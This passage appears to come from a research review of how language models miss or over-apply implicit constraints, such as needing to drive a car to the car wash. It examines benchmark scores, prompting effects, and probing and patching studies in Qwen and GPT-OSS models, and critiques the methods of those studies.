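Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by ordinary accuracy because it never missed a constraint. But in 19 scenarios it usually still applied the constraint after the edit had removed it, so it ranks fourth by selectivity. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

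Models still miss constraints of the car wash type, where some object has to be at the destination. On the 16 scenarios of this type, the models chose correctly 73% of the time when the constraint applied, compared with 92% or more on the other types. GPT-5.4 scored 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%. In an earlier benchmark from the same group, 14 models did worse when the misleading cue was strong, answering 70% of questions correctly, compared with 84% when it was weak.

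*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports even lower scores on such questions. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. Eight models averaged 40% on this category, which tied for the hardest of 20. The category contains only five questions. It also lacks versions without the constraint, so correct answers might come from reasoning or from caution. Wrong answers are easier to interpret, because a model that recommends walking to the dock has not acted on the constraint.

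### Models that state the constraint and ignore it

Getting a model to state the constraint often helps. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested a prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe the situation, task, action and result before answering. The model's accuracy on the car wash question rose from 0% to 85% over 20 trials. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy only to 30%.

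The improvement is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same framework on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The framework alone produced the right answer in 100 of 100 trials, but inside two long prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it did so in 0 of 20 trials with the first and 6 of 20 with the second. With the second prompt, seven responses mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, but only two of them recommended driving. The other four correct responses never mentioned the constraint.

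Li, Zhang and colleagues found that prompts of this kind rarely improve selectivity. On their earlier benchmark, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score by 9 percentage points. In the paired test, the same instruction left accuracy on constraint-present scenarios almost unchanged and made the model apply absent constraints more often, so selectivity fell by 0.04. Only one of the 12 planned comparisons, which tested three prompts on four models, showed a reliable gain, of 0.04.

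Wu and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026. Their 1,145 prompts ask for a plan or calculation that depends on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the impossible premise most often, in 54.8% of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept prompts that a strong model had already failed.

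In many failures, the model recognised the impossibility but complied anyway. This happened on 21.7% of the prompts for GPT-5.5 and 44.0% for GLM-5.1. Wu and colleagues put GLM-5.1's rate of compliance after recognition at 86.2%, but they exclude cases in which it recognised the impossibility and refused. Including those cases lowers the rate to about 56%. The corresponding rates are 28% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

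The researchers took the prompts where four models, including GLM-5.1, had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model gave a sound answer in over 90% of these cases. So the models had encoded the relevant fact, and the task kept them from acting on it. The same may hold for the car wash, though when a model never mentions the constraint, there is no direct evidence that it considered it.

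### Probing and patching a hidden constraint

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the constraint inside two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote several versions of each of 100 scenarios, including one that leaves the constraint unstated, one that removes it, and one that states it in an added sentence.

They first trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the unstated version from the removed one, using the vector at the last token of the prompt. They kept all versions of a scenario on the same side of the train-test split. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time at layer 27 of Qwen3-14B and 88.0% of the time at layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B.

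The patching experiment tested whether this vector affects the answer. The researchers ran the version that states the constraint, saved the vector at the last token, and copied it into a run of one of the other versions at the same layer. They measured the lead of the right answer over the tempting wrong one, as a difference of natural logarithms (in nats):

| Model | Version that received the vector | Lead before | Lead after | Change |
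|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint unstated | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint removed | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint unstated | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint removed | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

A rise of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 590. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that both models encode the constraint but fail to route it to the decision. In their interpretation, a stronger signal fixes the failure in Qwen3-14B, while the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B don't use the signal at all. The probe's output correlated only weakly with the right answer's lead over the wrong one, at 0.13 in Qwen3-14B and 0.22 in GPT-OSS-20B.

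The probe may be detecting the edited wording rather than the constraint, because the two sets of prompts it is trained to separate differ in their words as well as in whether the constraint applies. If the edited prompts tend to be longer, or to mention picking something up, a probe could tell them apart without detecting any constraint. Splitting the data by scenario prevents the probe from memorising a particular car wash, but not from learning wording that many edits share.

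Accuracy in the early layers is a reason to suspect this. It was already 80% at layer 3 in Qwen3-14B and 82% at layer 2 in GPT-OSS-20B, when a model has probably done little inference about what a car wash requires. Accuracy later rose to 94.5% in Qwen3-14B, which may reflect such inference or only a better summary of the wording. The scenarios also come from the group's earlier benchmark. Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 pairs from that benchmark and found that the two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average, and that only four pairs met their standard for a minimal edit.

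A classifier that sees only the words of the prompt would be a useful baseline. If it also reached 90%, we could infer little about the model from the probe's accuracy. A stricter test would use words that affect the decision differently in different scenarios. For example, "lamp" removes the constraint when the question is how to carry something home, but not when it is whether a shop repairs electrical goods. The probe's output should differ between these scenarios only if it detects constraints rather than words.

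The patching results are also hard to interpret because, by layer 27 of 40, the last token's vector may already contain the answer as well as the constraint. Copying that vector could then transfer "drive" directly, which would not show that the model can use the constraint to reach that answer.

The small effect on the constraint-removed version seems to count against a simple transfer of "drive", which should have strongly favoured the wrong answer in that version. Both versions received the same vector at the last token, so the later layers could distinguish them only by attending to earlier tokens, unless the researchers scored different answer words for the two versions. So the result may depend partly on the later layers' attention to the prompt, which the study didn't measure. Blocking that attention during the patched run would test this.

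For GPT-OSS-20B, the lead was close to zero even before patching. This model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may not have formed a preference by the last token of the prompt. Because only a few layers follow layer 20, copying the vector there should have carried over much of any clear preference present at that token in the version that states the constraint. Measuring the lead in that version without patching would show whether such a preference existed. Without that measurement, the result is weak evidence that the model encodes the constraint but does not use it.

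### Two classifications of GPT-5.4

The probing study and *The Model Says Walk* share some authors but give different results for GPT-5.4. In the probing study, Li, Krishnan and Padman classified 14 models by subtracting accuracy on constraint-absent questions from accuracy on constraint-present ones. They classified a model as over-applying constraints if the difference was above 0.10. GPT-5.4 scored 0.03, which they call balanced. The same subtraction on the data in *The Model Says Walk* gives 0.22 for GPT-5.4, the highest of the ten models in that paper.

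The results for GPT-OSS-120B also conflict, as they do for GPT-5.4. It scored −0.19 in the probing study, which classifies it as missing constraints, but its figures in *The Model Says Walk* give +0.11.

| | *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* | *The Model Says Walk*, paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | From the earlier benchmark | Rebuilt so that the two versions differ by a minimal edit |
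| Grading | Another model, Qwen3-32B, judges the response | A program reads a choice between two labelled options |
| Data collected | May 2026 | July 2026 |

When Li, Zhang and colleagues told a judge model which constraint a scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct constraint-absent answers as wrong. It made no such errors when given only the question, the right answer and the response. This fault would make a model seem to over-apply constraints, so it can't explain why GPT-5.4 looked balanced under the judge. The difference in scenarios is a more likely cause, although changes to the model between May and July could also be responsible. Running both sets of scenarios with the same grading would settle the question.

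The judge's errors could explain a different conflict, over how reasoning affects answers to constraint-absent questions. In the probing study, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 60% of these questions without extended thinking, but on at most 4% with it. One of the accuracies reported with thinking is −0.02, which is impossible. In *The Model Says Walk*, telling the same model to think step by step changed its choices on these questions by about one percentage point. The claim that reasoning makes models apply constraints almost everywhere therefore needs to be checked with a different grading method.

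### When the prompt contains the answer

The car wash question requires an inference that the model may not make. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by putting the answer in the prompt. A typical prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1 and then "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, and asks for the value of KEY1. A harder task assigns several values to one key in turn and asks for the first. The filler repeats a competing word 12 times to draw the model away from the right one.

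They trained a linear probe to identify the right word from the vector at the last position of Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the probe's accuracy on trials in which the model itself had named a wrong word from a list of about 50, so guessing would give 2%:

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy on all trials | Probe at layer 18 | Probe at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20% | 8% | 74% |
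| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 3% | 39% |
| One key, first value | 256 | 7% | 4% | 35% |
| One key, first value | 512 | 0% | 2% | 12% |

The model converts this final vector into scores for its vocabulary, essentially by multiplying it by a matrix, and the probe does much the same with its own matrix. So at 256 tokens, when the model answered "banana", the vector often contained enough information to identify "apple", but in a form that the model's matrix didn't turn into that answer. The low accuracy at layer 18 suggests that this information arrived late or was not yet in a form the probe could read.

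The vector could contain the word without encoding that it belongs to KEY1. Because the template always asks for KEY1, the probe could succeed by detecting traces of both words and learning to discount the one that the filler repeats. Asking for KEY1 in half the trials and KEY2 in the rest would show whether the vector links the word to the key in the question.

With 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 0 of 400 trials. When Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler, it answered correctly in 399 of 400. Each repetition puts a new copy of the answer closer to the question, where attention can retrieve it. The result doesn't show that the answer had already reached the last position, because Karim and colleagues report no probe at 1,024 tokens, and the probe's accuracy had fallen by half between 256 and 512 tokens.

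Nearby copies might also help simply by making "apple" frequent and recent. Karim and colleagues designed two controls for this, restating something irrelevant and restating the wrong word, but they don't report results for either. In the harder task with 2,048 filler tokens, restating improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 0% to 0.3%, because the model had mostly stopped answering with any of the listed words.

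Karim and colleagues patched the outputs of attention and MLP layers from runs with random filler, which seldom misled the model, into runs where the model failed. They didn't measure attention weights, despite the paper's title. Copying one late attention layer's output restored up to 18% of the lead the right word had lost in Qwen, 23% in Llama and 36% in Gemma. Copying the last MLP layer's output reduced the lead further in Qwen and Gemma, by 20% and 19% of the amount lost.

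They interpret the second result as late MLP layers corrupting the right answer. But if those layers caused the failures, replacing their outputs with ones from successful runs should have helped, and it made the results worse. The patching suggests instead that the failures come from what late attention layers bring to the last position. In Gemma, removing one head increased the right word's lead over its competitor, while removing another reduced it. These errors may therefore depend on attention, even though some information about the right word gets through.

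### Attention to a constraint that loses

If the probe in Qwen3-14B does detect the constraint, the model often encodes the relevant information when it answers wrongly. The probe was wrong on 5.5% of the scenarios and the model on about 24%, so the probe correctly identified whether the constraint applied in at least three quarters of the model's errors. Only attention can bring that information from earlier tokens to the last position. Low attention to "wash my car" is therefore not needed to explain such an error, because information can reach the last position and still not determine the answer.

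The distance curves suggest how a model could encode a constraint without acting on it. In Qwen3-32B, a 10-metre trip for coffee scores +8.4 in favour of walking. Changing the errand to the car wash lowers the score to +4.9, and the model still answers "walk". A head could give most of its attention to the goal and pass on everything useful about it, and the distance would still outweigh it. Contribution weights wouldn't reveal this either, because they only measure effects up to the output of attention. An error detector that looks for constraint tokens with little attention would miss the mistake.

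Increasing attention to the goal might correct the answer by making the model favour driving, but it might also make the model tell someone who only wants a gift card to drive. Steering would therefore need the same paired test as prompting, with selectivity as the measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest probing and patching on their minimal pairs as a next step, and the same pairs would suit a study of attention. Researchers could measure how much "couch" and "lamp" contribute at the last position, compare those contributions between right and wrong answers, and then block attention from that position to those words to see whether the model still treats the two objects differently.
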